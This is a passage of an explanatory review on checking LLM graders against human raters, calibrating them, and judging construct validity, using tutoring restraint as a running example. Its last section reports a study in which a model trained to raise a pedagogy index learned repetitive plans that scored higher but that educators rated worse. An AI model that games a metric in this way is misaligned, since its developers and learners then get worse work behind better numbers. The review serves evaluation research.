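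Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| First answer, ties excluded | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Follow-up, ties included | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Follow-up, ties excluded | 85% | 82% | 50% |

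The well-known claim that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time is based on results that exclude ties. Excluding ties removed about a third of the comparisons and raised the agreement that random verdicts would produce from 33% to 50%. With ties included, GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as a second person did, so the claim that it matches human raters depends less on excluding ties than the 80% figure does.

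Chatbot Arena gave a similar result. Its visitors put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots and voted for the better reply. On a sample of 3,000 votes, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time excluding ties and 64% including them. Each visitor voted on their own conversation, so there is no rate of agreement between humans for comparison.

Agreement also rose with the difference between the two chatbots, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Two versions of the same tutor will usually be closely matched, so a developer comparing them can expect agreement closer to 70%.

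The researchers also showed people GPT-4's reasoning when their votes differed from its verdict. People called the verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had probably overlooked something, though others may just have found a fluent explanation persuasive.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer graders haven't scored much higher. The best one in Norman and colleagues' 2026 test almost exactly matched GPT-4's 85%. There is probably little room for improvement because people disagree with each other.

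All of these figures concern general preferences. The prompt asked GPT-4 which answer was better overall and told it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that this mixed several qualities. They expected the method to extend to other properties, such as honesty, with a modified prompt, but they didn't test this. The difference is serious for a tutoring metric, because a reply that solves the whole problem may win on helpfulness and detail while showing no restraint.

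### Tests on specific criteria

EUDAIMONIA is much closer to a custom metric. It has nine rules against behaviour that could make users too attached to a chatbot, such as flattering them, claiming human experiences or using hooks to prolong the conversation. For each reply, the grader decides whether the chatbot broke one particular rule. In the first check, six people labelled 90 replies, two to each reply. The grader, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. With only 90 replies, a gap of two points could easily be chance. The grader did somewhat worse in a second check on 180 new replies, 20 for each rule.

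*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests voice assistants in conversations among several people. In one example, a parent orders a birthday gift and asks the assistant to keep it secret from their daughter, who later asks about the package. The grader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads a transcript and marks each criterion as pass or fail. Eleven people recruited online supplied 869 labels, and the grader agreed with them slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

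This comparison is flawed because the raters could see the grader's written evidence while they worked, which may have drawn their labels towards the grader's. If so, it would have raised their agreement with the grader more than their agreement with each other, since two raters move closer together only when the evidence sways both.

*NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a chatbot makes the right kind of conversational move. For instance, when a user says "Got it", the chatbot should acknowledge this and stop explaining. Mistral Large, a 2024 model, labels the reply as an answer, a repetition, a paraphrase and so on. Fixed rules then determine which labels pass.

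The grader and one human annotator chose the same label for 78.3% of 60 replies (κ = 0.75) and reached the same pass/fail result for 95.0% (κ = 0.90). Of the 13 replies they labelled differently, ten still received the same pass/fail result. This is the highest agreement of the four checks, but with only one annotator, there is no agreement between humans to compare it with.

| | Material that people labelled | Grader and a person | Two people |
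|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA*, first check | 90 replies | 86.7%, κ = 0.71 | 88.9%, κ = 0.76 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, second check | 180 replies | 82.2%, κ = 0.65 | 86.7%, κ = 0.73 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 458 criteria across 216 replies | 82.6%, κ = 0.63 | 79.3%, κ = 0.56 |
| Moore and colleagues | 60 replies | 95.0%, κ = 0.90 | not measured |

Khan Academy's engagement grader, too, agreed with an expert about as closely as two experts agreed with each other.

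The HealthBench comparison is far larger. Physicians marked whether chatbot replies met 34 criteria, on matters such as emergency referrals and asking for missing context, and OpenAI compared their labels with those of GPT-4.1. OpenAI measured agreement with macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is high only if both are high.

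Like κ, macro F1 is low for a grader that gives every reply the same label. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would have a macro F1 of only about 0.44 (the average of 0.87 for "met" and zero for "not met"). GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, its agreement with physicians and the physicians' agreement with each other both ranged from 55% to 75%. That is a modest standard, but the argument for replacement only requires a grader to agree with physicians as well as another physician does.

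### What the successes share

Most of these graders answered narrow yes/no questions about something visible in the text, using explicit rules. EUDAIMONIA's second check shows how much the visible evidence matters, because the same grader did very well on some rules and poorly on others. A sentence such as "I went hiking last weekend" is enough to show that a chatbot has claimed human experiences, and on that rule the grader agreed with people 97.5% of the time, compared with 95% between people.

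On flattery, the grader agreed with people 70% of the time, while people agreed with each other 90% of the time. The grader had to decide whether praise went beyond what the user's message deserved, which it couldn't do by looking for a particular phrase. People evidently shared a standard that was missing from the written rule. Each figure is based on 20 replies, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 65% on the same replies, so the problem isn't limited to one grader.

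The same difference could appear in a tutoring metric. It is usually plain from the transcript whether the tutor stated the final answer, but deciding whether a hint gave more help than the student needed is more like judging flattery.

Explicit rules also leave less to the grader's judgement. Moore and colleagues, for example, define a repetition as the same words again and a paraphrase as different words for the same thing. A 2024 model may be capable enough to apply definitions like these.

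In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations in which the user gradually became more hostile. GPT-4o rated the chatbots from 1 to 10 on respectful tone, ethical guidance, empathy, and specificity and engagement. Three trained people rated 70 of the dialogues with the same rubric, without seeing GPT-4o's scores. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the average human rating was 0.65 for empathy, 0.54 for tone, 0.38 for specificity and engagement, and 0.34 for ethical guidance.

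These correlations look low beside the κ values above, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. The human raters didn't agree very closely with each other either. Deng and colleagues report a reliability of about 0.7 for the average of the three raters, which suggests that a fourth person would have correlated with that average at roughly 0.5 to 0.6. By this rough standard, GPT-4o did as well as another person would have on empathy and tone but worse on the other two qualities.

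So graders don't necessarily fail on broad qualities such as empathy. The study also differs from the successful ones in several ways, including an older grader and a ten-point scale, so it can't show which difference mattered most.

### Small samples and interested authors

One objection is that most of these checks are small and that the benchmarks' creators ran them. Moore and colleagues had one annotator, and EUDAIMONIA's annotators belonged to the research group that created it. A team that finds poor agreement will also tend to fix its rubric or change its grader before publishing, so published figures probably skew towards high agreement.

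EUDAIMONIA describes rewriting its rules until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched the researchers' own reading of each requirement. Using the same rules, GPT-5.4 reached a κ of only 0.60 with people in the first check and 0.44 in the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose verdicts hadn't shaped the rules either, reached 0.72 and 0.59. The tuning may therefore explain some of Claude's success, but other graders can do well without it.

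Defenders of LLM graders can point to larger, more independent tests. OpenAI published HealthBench's physician labels, and outside teams have used them to test other graders. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, a model with downloadable weights, on all 29,511 cases. The model's macro F1 was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians measured against their colleagues. This is good evidence for the view because the sample is large and the team did not help collect the labels.

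*ClinConsensus* (2026) addresses the complaint about size but not the one about independence. It compares graders with two groups of physicians on 82,500 yes/no decisions in Chinese. GPT-5.1 with a strict prompt had an average macro F1 of 0.759, slightly below the 0.777 of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. A grader that the benchmark's own team trained for the task reached 0.826.

Other outside tests are less favourable. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found a macro F1 of 0.667 to 0.674 for its graders on 52 HealthBench cases, compared with 0.728 between physicians. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five graders on 6,853 of the HealthBench labels. GPT-5 marked criteria as met almost 19 percentage points less often than physicians did, while the closest grader was 3.8 points below them. Some of the other graders passed many replies that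 physicians had failed.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found that raw agreement between graders and experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. Graders can match human raters on large samples that their developers didn't label, but a more capable model isn't reliably a better grader. Based on the medical evidence, *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion. It cites a comparison in which the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

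Two graders that agree with physicians about equally well can still give a chatbot quite different scores. GPT-4.1 and Gemma-4-31B have similar macro F1 scores on HealthBench's physician labels. Yet when *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade gpt-oss-120b, the model's score was 11.6 points higher than in OpenAI's results on the hardest questions and 6.4 points lower on the 34 criteria that physicians had labelled. Some of the difference may come from how the two runs were done, but much of it probably comes from the graders' own biases.

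LLM graders agree more closely on rankings than on absolute scores. When three graders scored the same replies for EUDAIMONIA, GPT-5.4 was stricter than Claude Opus 4.6 on every model, by 2 to 13 points, but the rankings from any two graders correlated at 0.96 or more. The models in that test broke the rules in 14% to 68% of checks. Two versions of one tutor will usually be much closer together, so graders may agree less on how to rank them. A team choosing between versions can still tolerate a grader that is too strict if it is equally strict with both, but a team that has promised to keep answer leakage below 5% of conversations needs an accurate rate.

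## The view that every grader must be calibrated to its own task

A grader that agrees closely with people on one task may do much worse on the next. Some researchers therefore hold that agreement on one criterion, in one subject or with one group of people is weak evidence of agreement anywhere else, so every metric needs its own human labels. The developer uses these labels to check the grader and, where it falls short, to calibrate it by adjusting its prompt, rubric or scores.

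Calibrating every grader to its own task takes a lot of annotators' time. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) report in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* that their annotators needed 24 to 36 minutes for each customer-service conversation. At that pace, one annotator would need 16 to 24 working days for the study's 242 conversations.

### Agreement that doesn't carry over

Agreement depends on whose labels the developer collects. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 instructions about diet and 25 about mental health. GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-turbo answered each one, and GPT-4, the grader, chose the better answer. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists also chose between the answers in their own fields, as did ten lay people per field.

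| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 in the role of an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |

Random choices would agree half the time. A developer who had asked only lay people would have seen about the same agreement as Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 and might have trusted the grader. The experts' written reasons help explain the gap. GPT-4 often judged more detailed answers to be clearer, while psychologists worried that too much detail would confuse or alarm a client. GPT-4 also overlooked harmful advice, such as an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms.

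Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert seems to have helped slightly, but all its percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that the study counted one verdict per instruction. If so, the new role changed the result for one instruction in 25. GPT-4 is also an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current graders. The choice of raters still matters, because students may well prefer a tutor's full solution where their teacher would have wanted a hint.

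Agreement also varies by criterion, even when the raters and texts stay the same. In Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, three people and five LLM graders scored 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages. For whether an answer met its task's checkable requirements, the LLM graders' scores correlated with human scores 88% as strongly as human scores did with each other. The figure was 66% for hallucinations (made-up claims) and 58% for whether the language was acceptable.

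In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) found a similar split with a much newer grader. Their chatbot answers students' questions about postponing university exams and runs on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Three people scored its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2 on both groundedness (whether the chatbot's source documents support the answer) and correctness. GPT-5.4 applied the same rubric, with three scored examples in its prompt.

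| Weighted κ | Groundedness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people, first version | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 and people, first version | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 and people, second version | 0.39 | 0.46 |

The second version ran the same chatbot model at full numerical precision through a different provider. Agreement on correctness more than tripled, although the grader, rubric and questions stayed the same. Farinas and colleagues suspect that the grader agrees with people more closely when the answers are better. These κ values are rough because there were only 43 questions, but exact matches on correctness also rose from 18 to 30.

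The average correctness score people gave rose from 1.24 to 1.43 between versions, but GPT-5.4's scores rose much less. A team that relied on the grader to compare the versions would have missed most of the gain.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, also found that agreement depends on the text being graded. GPT-5.4-mini passed a formal test for replacing a human reviewer on human-written solutions but failed it on LLM-written ones. Similarly, a tutoring metric that agrees with human reviewers on transcripts of human tutors may not agree with them on transcripts of a chatbot.

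### The voice-agent study

Singh and colleagues compared scores from two graders, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, with human scores on retail and telecom conversations. For each metric, they divided the average human score by the grader's average, so a ratio of 1 means the averages match. The table shows the range of these ratios across both graders and three versions of the voice agent.

| Metric | Telecom | Retail |
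|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency: how close the agent came to the fewest possible turns | 0.8–1.0 | 0.8–0.9 |
| Irreversible action safety: whether it confirmed risky actions first | 4.0–6.1 | 1.2–1.8 |
| User experience score: how much users had to repeat or correct themselves | 0.5–0.6 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Recovery turns: how many turns it took to recover from an error | 1.5–6.1 | 0.8–2.3 |

Graders and people gave similar average scores for turn efficiency in both domains. Both graders scored user experience, the closest of the four metrics to a measure of frustration, about twice as high as people did. The largest gap was in the telecom safety scores. Singh and colleagues think the rubric was ambiguous about problems such as locked SIM cards. Passing the customer to a human is the safe response in these cases, but the graders sometimes treated it as a failure to finish the task.

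All these figures are averages over many conversations. A ratio of 1 could therefore hide many disagreements that cancel out.

To calibrate the graders, Singh and colleagues propose a straight-line correction for each metric:

$$\hat{h} = \alpha_m a + \beta_m$$

Here $a$ is the grader's score, $\hat{h}$ is the estimated human score, and $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_m$ are numbers the developer fits for metric $m$. Singh and colleagues relied on the correlation between average human and grader scores across ten metrics, and didn't fit these lines or test them on new conversations. The correlation in retail was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5, but in telecom it was only 0.30 and 0.59. They conclude that simple rescaling has good support in retail and may not be enough in telecom.

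The two retail correlations are weaker than they look because much of each comes from one metric, recovery turns. This metric is a count that averaged about 2 to 2.5, while all the other averages were below 1. Without it, the correlations drop to about 0.70 and 0.76. More importantly, a correlation across metrics doesn't show whether the grader's scores on any one metric rise and fall with people's scores from one conversation to the next, which they must do for a correction for that metric to work.

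A correction that works in one domain can fail badly in another. In retail, multiplying GPT-4.1's average score for irreversible action safety by 1.36 gives the human average. In telecom, the same factor raises its average only from 0.20 to 0.27, while the human average is 0.99.

A correction also needs a stable human score to match. For one version of the telecom agent, the three annotators' average counts of recovery turns were 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0, so a correction that fits one annotator would be wrong for the other two.

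### How LLM-Rubric predicts individual raters

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, handle such differences by predicting each rater separately. They tested their method on a chatbot that answers questions about Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It works in four steps:

1. The developer writes a rubric of multiple-choice questions. This one has nine. Eight cover specific qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and the ninth asks how satisfied the user would be overall, from 1 to 4.
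2. An LLM answers each question in a separate call. Software records the probability of every possible answer, not just the most likely one. For satisfaction, this could be 5% for a score of 1, 15% for 2, 50% for 3 and 30% for 4.
3. The probabilities for all nine questions go into a small neural network. Some of its weights are the same for every rater, and others belong to one rater.
4. The network gives a probability for each score that this particular rater might choose. The average of these scores, weighted by their probabilities, is the prediction.

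In simplified form, the first layer of the network for rater $a$ is:

$$z = \sigma\big((W + W^a)\,x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the list of probabilities from the LLM, $W$ holds the shared weights, $W^a$ holds that rater's adjustments, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. If one rater dislikes long replies more than the others do, $W^a$ can give conciseness more influence on that rater's predicted satisfaction.

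Hashemi and colleagues left the LLM unchanged and trained only the network, using 741 ratings that 24 raters gave to 250 simulated conversations. They first trained it to predict the answers to all nine questions, then trained it further with a focus on satisfaction. For the test, 13 of the same raters held 223 real conversations with the chatbot and rated their own experience.

The table gives the root-mean-square error for satisfaction, a typical distance between predicted and actual score that counts large misses more heavily.

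| Method | Error on real conversations |
|---|---|
| The LLM's most likely answer | 1.19 |
| The average of the LLM's answers, weighted by probability | 0.90 |
| The same guess for every conversation | 0.82 |
| Network using only the satisfaction question | 0.78 |
| LLM-Rubric without rater-specific weights | 0.60 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.42 |

Asking the LLM directly about satisfaction was worse than always guessing the average score from the training data. LLM-Rubric's error was roughly half that of the constant guess. Calibrating the satisfaction question alone hardly helped, so most of the improvement came from the eight specific questions and the rater-specific weights.

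The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at only 0.35, which is hard to reconcile with such a low error. At that correlation, ratings with a standard deviation of about 0.82 would leave an error of at least 0.77. The researchers may have calculated the correlation separately for each rater, which would remove the differences between generous and strict raters. If so, LLM-Rubric was good at estimating a rater's usual scores but much worse at finding the conversations that rater liked least. Finding those conversations matters more to a developer looking for frustrated users.

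These tests used gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, which is now very old. Its own scores for redundancy, conciseness and efficiency barely correlated with people's. A current model would probably do better when asked directly, leaving less for the network to correct. It could also improve the network's input. The error fell to 0.29 when the researchers added the rater's own answers to the eight specific questions.

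The method also needs labels from every rater it predicts, and the average rater in the training data had judged 31 conversations. Hashemi and colleagues report that a fifth of the training data, or about 150 ratings, was enough for reasonably good results. They didn't test the network on another subject. To get a single final score, they suggest averaging the predictions for a group of trusted raters, which for a tutoring chatbot might be a few experienced teachers.

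### Cheaper ways to adjust a grader

Most teams will try something simpler before they train a network. They could also leave the grader unchanged and correct its final rate statistically, but that wouldn't show which conversations it had misjudged.

The easiest change is to add a few labelled examples to the prompt. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), five examples per criterion raised agreement by 5 to 12 percentage points for three small models. A fourth model gained 44 points on one criterion and lost 30 on another, so its overall agreement barely changed. The study used only 44 test cases, but the fourth model's result is a good reason to check each criterion separately after adding examples.

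The mix of labels in the examples can also bias the grader. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether answers to questions about videos matched the correct answers, and changed only the four examples in the prompt. When at least half of the examples were rejections, the grader's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate. With three acceptances and one rejection, it accepted 86% of the 200 answers, while people accepted 56.5%. It wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7.

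Ahmad and colleagues had only one set with mostly acceptances, and it also contained a different mix of questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect may also be smaller in more capable models. Still, balancing the examples takes little effort, and a developer who instead fills the prompt with examples of good restraint could get a leakage rate that is too low.

A grader can also overfit to a small set of examples, because one unusual case may influence every later verdict. Ahmad and colleagues measured accuracy with a single example in the prompt, and it ranged from 53% to 71% over five random draws. The model that answered the questions saw the same example, so some of this variation may have come from its answers rather than the grader.

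Rewriting the instructions carries a similar risk even with hundreds of labels. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers labelled 540 texts for faithfulness to their input data. They then revised a grading prompt until DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores came closer to their own. On 108 new texts, DeepSeek's weighted κ fell from 0.56 to 0.35, while a second model, Kimi, stayed at 0.71 with the same prompt. The revisions had probably fitted DeepSeek's mistakes on the first set.

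Training the grader itself on human labels may also achieve less than it appears to. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on people's scores for health answers. Before training, the models' scores varied about a third as much as people's, and afterwards slightly more. Yet their average correlation with people's scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13, so the models had learned to use the whole scale without learning much about which answers people preferred.

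A developer can also split a broad criterion into yes/no questions. "Did the tutor help too much?" could become "Did the tutor state the answer?", "Did it carry out a step?" and "Had the student already tried that step?" *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design software specifications, used yes/no questions of this kind. On 852 verdicts, a single LLM verdict agreed with a human reviewer at κ = 0.74 on average, and two reviewers agreed with each other at 0.75. The benchmark didn't compare these questions with a single broad one, so its results don't show how much of the agreement came from splitting.

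Overfitting becomes a risk when the developer uses human labels to decide how to combine the answers. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible answer patterns, and most of them cannot occur in a sample of 100 conversations. A simple rule, such as failing any reply that states the answer, is safer than one fitted to every pattern. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) supports this in the related case of combining several graders. On real benchmarks, simple combinations often captured most of the useful signal, and tables of every combination were worthwhile only when there were enough labels to fill them.

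Rubricon, a system by Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, automates the writing and revision of the rubric and needs no human labels. It starts with responses from a strong and a weak model to the same task. An LLM drafts five rubrics, and the system keeps the one whose criteria best separate the two models. For a criterion $c$, the measure of separation is:

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of the strong model} - \text{pass rate of the weak model}$$

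The system then adds criteria for missing requirements. To find gaps, it has an LLM write bad responses that the current rubric might miss, and responses that meet every criterion but may still leave something out. Finally, it removes criteria that the weak model passes clearly more often than the strong one, and criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy.

Rankings from Rubricon's rubrics had an average correlation of 0.43 with rankings from expert rubrics across four benchmarks, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. On a deliberately hard set of human preferences, Rubricon's rubrics picked the preferred response in 59.8% of the pairs with clearly different scores (chance would give 50%). Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the result.

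Rubricon can overfit the difference between its two models, though not human labels, which it doesn't use. This could be a serious problem for a tutor, because the strong model may simply solve more problems correctly. A criterion that rewards complete solutions would then separate the models well, while one that rewards restraint could look misleading and be discarded. The notes and reference answers that Rubricon accepts from experts might prevent this, but a developer would still need teachers' labels to check. Yoshida and colleagues' method, which refines a rubric against experts' own comments, at least starts from the standard it is supposed to capture.

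All these methods still need a final test on fresh labels, and criteria drift can make older labels a poor basis for adjusting the grader.

### Do stronger models remove the need?

Supporters of replacing human raters can answer that the weakest results come from obsolete graders. Szymanski and colleagues used GPT-4, and LLM-Rubric used an even weaker model. Several graders from 2026, including *SLR-Eval*, come close to human agreement without any training on the task. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini classified responses for stereotypes in three tasks and approached the agreement between two people on all of them.

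The task seems to matter more than the model's capability. The larger GPT-5.4 should have done at least as well on the exam chatbot if capability were the main factor, but its κ for correctness was 0.14, on a scale that people applied fairly consistently. In the voice-agent study, GPT-5's grades were not consistently closer to people's than GPT-4.1's were. Both comparisons are small or indirect, and newer models may do better, but neither supports the idea that one generation of progress is enough to solve the problem.

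Strong graders can also share a standard that differs from people's. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM graders scored legal reasoning about European human rights cases. They agreed with each other more than the human annotators did, but they agreed much less with the human consensus than with each other. Still, graders and people ranked the three systems in the same order, so a developer who only wanted to choose between those systems would have chosen correctly.

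*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It finds that graders seem to rely more on their training than on a task's specific instructions, as the reversed rubrics in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* also suggested. This is a particular risk for a restraint metric, which has to penalise some of the complete, helpful answers that training often favours.

The 2026 results therefore support a weaker version of the view. A strong grader with a clear, checkable criterion may need no adjustment, but its developer can't know this without labels from the task. *SLR-Eval* could use its grader with some confidence because two people had already labelled the same 852 criteria.

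## The view that agreement with raters does not make a metric valid

Human labels from a task can show that a grader matches people on that task. But the people and the grader usually work from the same rubric, so if the rubric describes the wrong thing, they can agree and both be wrong. Suppose a team defines pedagogical restraint as never stating the final answer. Two teachers and an LLM grader would easily agree on which replies meet that definition. Yet a tutor that carries out every step except the last would pass, and so would one that answers every question with "What do you think?"

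This argument comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or personality. It concerns construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after.

### What agreement leaves unchecked

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of this kind. They separate four levels, which for a restraint metric would look like this:

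1. The background concept is everything that people might mean by restraint in a tutor.
2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to things that a reader can observe. For example, the tutor doesn't carry out a step that the student has not yet tried.
3. The measurement instruments are the raters' instructions, the grader's prompt and the rule for combining scores.
4. The measurements are the scores themselves.

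Human raters with a rubric are also a measurement instrument, so checking an LLM grader against them compares two instruments built on the same definition. Low agreement suggests that something is wrong with an instrument, or that the definition is too vague to apply. High agreement doesn't show whether the team defined restraint well when it moved from the first level to the second. Some practitioners already check their instruments against labelled data and wonder whether that is enough. Wallach and colleagues reply that this relies on "a single, very narrow definition of validity".

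They list seven kinds of evidence about validity. Three of them are especially useful for a tutoring metric:

- **Content validity** concerns whether the definition covers the important parts of the concept and nothing else. A few experienced teachers could spot what "never states the final answer" leaves out just by reading it, before anyone has scored a transcript.
- **Convergent validity** concerns whether the scores resemble those from another, already validated measure of the same or a similar property. The team could ask trained observers to score the same conversations with an established observation scheme. The scores should also differ from measures of unrelated properties (discriminant validity). If restraint scores closely follow the length of the reply, the grader may just be rewarding short replies.
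- **Predictive validity** concerns whether the scores predict something outside the transcript that ought to follow from the property. If restraint makes students think, students with a restrained tutor should later solve more problems on their own.

Agreement between a grader and human raters is closest to convergent validity, but it is weak evidence of it because nobody has validated the human labels independently. Khan Academy found a link between engagement labels and next-item correctness, which is predictive evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in LLM evaluation, notes that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. A test can give the same score every time and still miss much of what it is supposed to measure.

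Evidence of this kind is often missing even from published benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even counting fairly thin evidence such as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. About a third compared their benchmark with others for similar properties, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

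These percentages are rough, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52. Just 17.1% of the benchmarks used LLM graders for at least some of their scoring, so most of the review concerns other kinds of scoring. Still, a company's private metric goes through no peer review, so there is little reason to expect better evidence for it.

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist, much of which applies to custom metrics. For example, they recommend measuring the parts of a composite property separately and reading the failures to check that they reflect the property being measured. A team could read its 50 lowest-scoring tutoring conversations. If many scored low because the student pasted in a garbled equation, the metric is partly measuring something else.

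### Expert ratings and what pupils learned

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, compared LLM scores with both expert ratings and pupils' learning. They had 16 LLMs rate transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade maths lessons from a study of about 350 American teachers in four school districts. The LLMs rated seven qualities, such as how well the teacher dealt with pupils' errors, with three kinds of prompt for each quality.

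Trained observers had already rated videos of the same lessons. The dataset also had a value-added score for each teacher, which estimates how much more or less the teacher's pupils learned in a year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict. Hardy and Kim compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, it is:

$$\tau = \text{share of pairs in the same order} - \text{share of pairs in the opposite order}$$

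For each pair of lessons, this asks whether two measures put the same lesson first.

The LLMs' ratings resembled one another more than they resembled the experts' ratings. Models that agreed more with the experts did not match learning gains correspondingly better, and many of them tended to give higher ratings to lessons by teachers whose pupils had learned less. Hardy and Kim tried keeping only the ratings on which three models agreed and, separately, giving more weight to models that did well on a test of pedagogical knowledge. Neither method helped, and both often made the match with learning gains worse, especially for behaviour management and the handling of errors. A team that uses several LLM graders as a jury therefore can't take their agreement as proof that they are right.

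The experts' own ratings barely tracked learning either. In Hardy and Kim's checks on four of the qualities, τ between expert ratings and value-added scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.12, which means the two measures put between 51 and 56 of every 100 pairs in the same order. Hardy and Kim expected a weak correlation, since one rating of a short stretch of teaching can reveal little about a whole year, and they argue that the correlation is real. But even a grader that copied these experts perfectly would be almost useless for telling from one lesson which class learned more.

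This supports the argument about validity better than the LLM results do. The LLMs didn't agree closely with the experts, so the study can't show what happens when agreement is high. The LLMs also read transcripts while the experts watched videos, and the simplest prompts described a quality in a sentence or two and asked for a number. Some of the models are now old, and a teacher with a whole class differs from a chatbot with one student.

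Hardy and Kim also estimate where the errors came from. The choice of model accounted for 4.8% of the variation, the prompt for 1.0% and the combination of the two for 1.4%. Including every other interaction that involves the model or the prompt brought the total to only half. They attribute much of the rest to the similar text that all LLMs are trained on. That may be right, but they defined error as the part of the learning gain that a rating failed to predict. Some of that error would be the same for every model because a short transcript can't predict a year of learning.

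### When a higher score made a tutor worse

Developers also change their chatbots to raise the score, and this can break a metric that seemed harmless while they were only reading it. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, tested this with a metric they call the Pedagogical Adaptivity Index. It measures how well a plan of learning activities suits a particular learner. It doesn't use an LLM grader. Software looks up the tutor's choices in fixed scoring tables, as follows:

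1. The tutor reads a description of a learner in 80 to 120 words. The description implies five conditions, including what the learner already knows and whether they are working alone.
2. The tutor plans five activities. For each activity it makes five decisions, such as how much support to give, and picks one of four options each time. This makes 25 choices.
3. The tables give each choice a score from −1 to +1, depending on the learner's conditions.
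4. The index is the average of the 25 scores.

The researchers first ran Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 2,000 scenarios, where it averaged +0.29. They then trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on the highest-scoring choices for 589 scenarios, including the 30 on which Gemini had scored lowest.

Thirty-one educators rated the plans for those 30 scenarios from 1 to 5, first in Gemini's version and several weeks later in the trained model's. They also rated eight plans that stayed the same. All the educators had a degree in education and were taking a graduate programme. None of them knew about the index or which plans had changed.

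| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Index, 30 corrected plans | +0.05 | +0.42 |
| Educators' rating, 30 corrected plans | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| Educators' rating, 8 unchanged plans | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The unchanged plans show that the educators had not simply become stricter.

The training went wrong because of how the index adds up scores. In an invented example that covers only the decision about support, the table's scores for a beginner are 0.8 for full guidance, 0.4 for partial guidance, −0.2 for coaching and −0.6 for independent work. A sensible teacher would withdraw support as the learner improves.

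| Activity | Gradual plan | Score | Repetitive plan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full guidance | 0.8 | Full guidance | 0.8 |
| 2 | Full guidance | 0.8 | Full guidance | 0.8 |
| 3 | Partial guidance | 0.4 | Full guidance | 0.8 |
| 4 | Coaching | −0.2 | Full guidance | 0.8 |
| 5 | Independent work | −0.6 | Full guidance | 0.8 |
| Average | | 0.24 | | 0.80 |

The repetitive plan wins easily, and no other plan can beat it:

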